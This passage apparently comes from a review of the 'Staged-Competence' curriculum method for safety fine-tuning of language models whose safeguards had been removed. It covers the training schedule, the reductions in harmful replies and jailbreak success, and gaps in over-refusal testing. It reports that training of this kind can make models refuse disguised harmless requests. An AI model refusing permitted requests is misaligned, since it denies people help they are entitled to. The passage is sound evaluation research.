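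The method, Staged-Competence, sorts the pairs from easy to hard and divides them into three stages of equal size. Each stage starts with the easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. After a fraction u of the stage, the share of pairs available is about √u, so about half are available after a quarter of the stage. When a stage ends, the trained model becomes the reference for measuring change in the next stage.

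This schedule gives the hardest pairs in each stage the least practice. Let d be a pair's position in its stage, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The pair becomes available at u = d². If the method draws evenly from the available pairs, its practice relative to the average is

$$\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{du}{\sqrt u}=2(1-d)$$

A pair three-quarters of the way up the difficulty ranking gets half the average amount of practice, and the hardest pair gets almost none. Since the three stages get equal time, no benefit of the method can come from giving extra weight to the hardest pairs.

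Staged-Competence clearly reduced harmful replies. Kumar and colleagues trained three models of eight or nine billion parameters whose safeguards other developers had removed. After ordinary training in random order, 23.5% of replies were harmful, averaged over the models and three safety tests. The share was 19.3% with a fixed order from easy to hard, 13.9% with gradual admission without stages, and 9.9% with Staged-Competence. The success rate of jailbreak attacks, averaged over five kinds, fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. These figures come from three training runs per model, so they are more reliable than most results in this area.

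The comparison doesn't fully explain the gain, because gradual admission also changes how often the model sees each pair. A run that admitted pairs gradually in random order would show whether difficulty matters, but Kumar and colleagues didn't include one.

They also examined kinds of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts. Harmful replies fell from 29.7% to 7.5% in these rare categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the common ones. The method therefore cut the rate by about three-quarters in both groups, but the rate remained higher in the rare categories.

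Over-refusal on XSTest stayed below 2% for all three models, and MMLU scores fell by one to three points. The XSTest result is encouraging, but the test can miss the kind of over-refusal that Gupta and colleagues found. After Self-RedTeam training, Llama-3.1-8B answered more of the harmless XSTest questions (94.9%, up from 92.4%) but fewer of the WildJailbreak look-alikes (93.6%, down from 98.4%). Kumar and colleagues measured over-refusal only on XSTest, so their method may increase refusals of disguised harmless requests without their results showing it.
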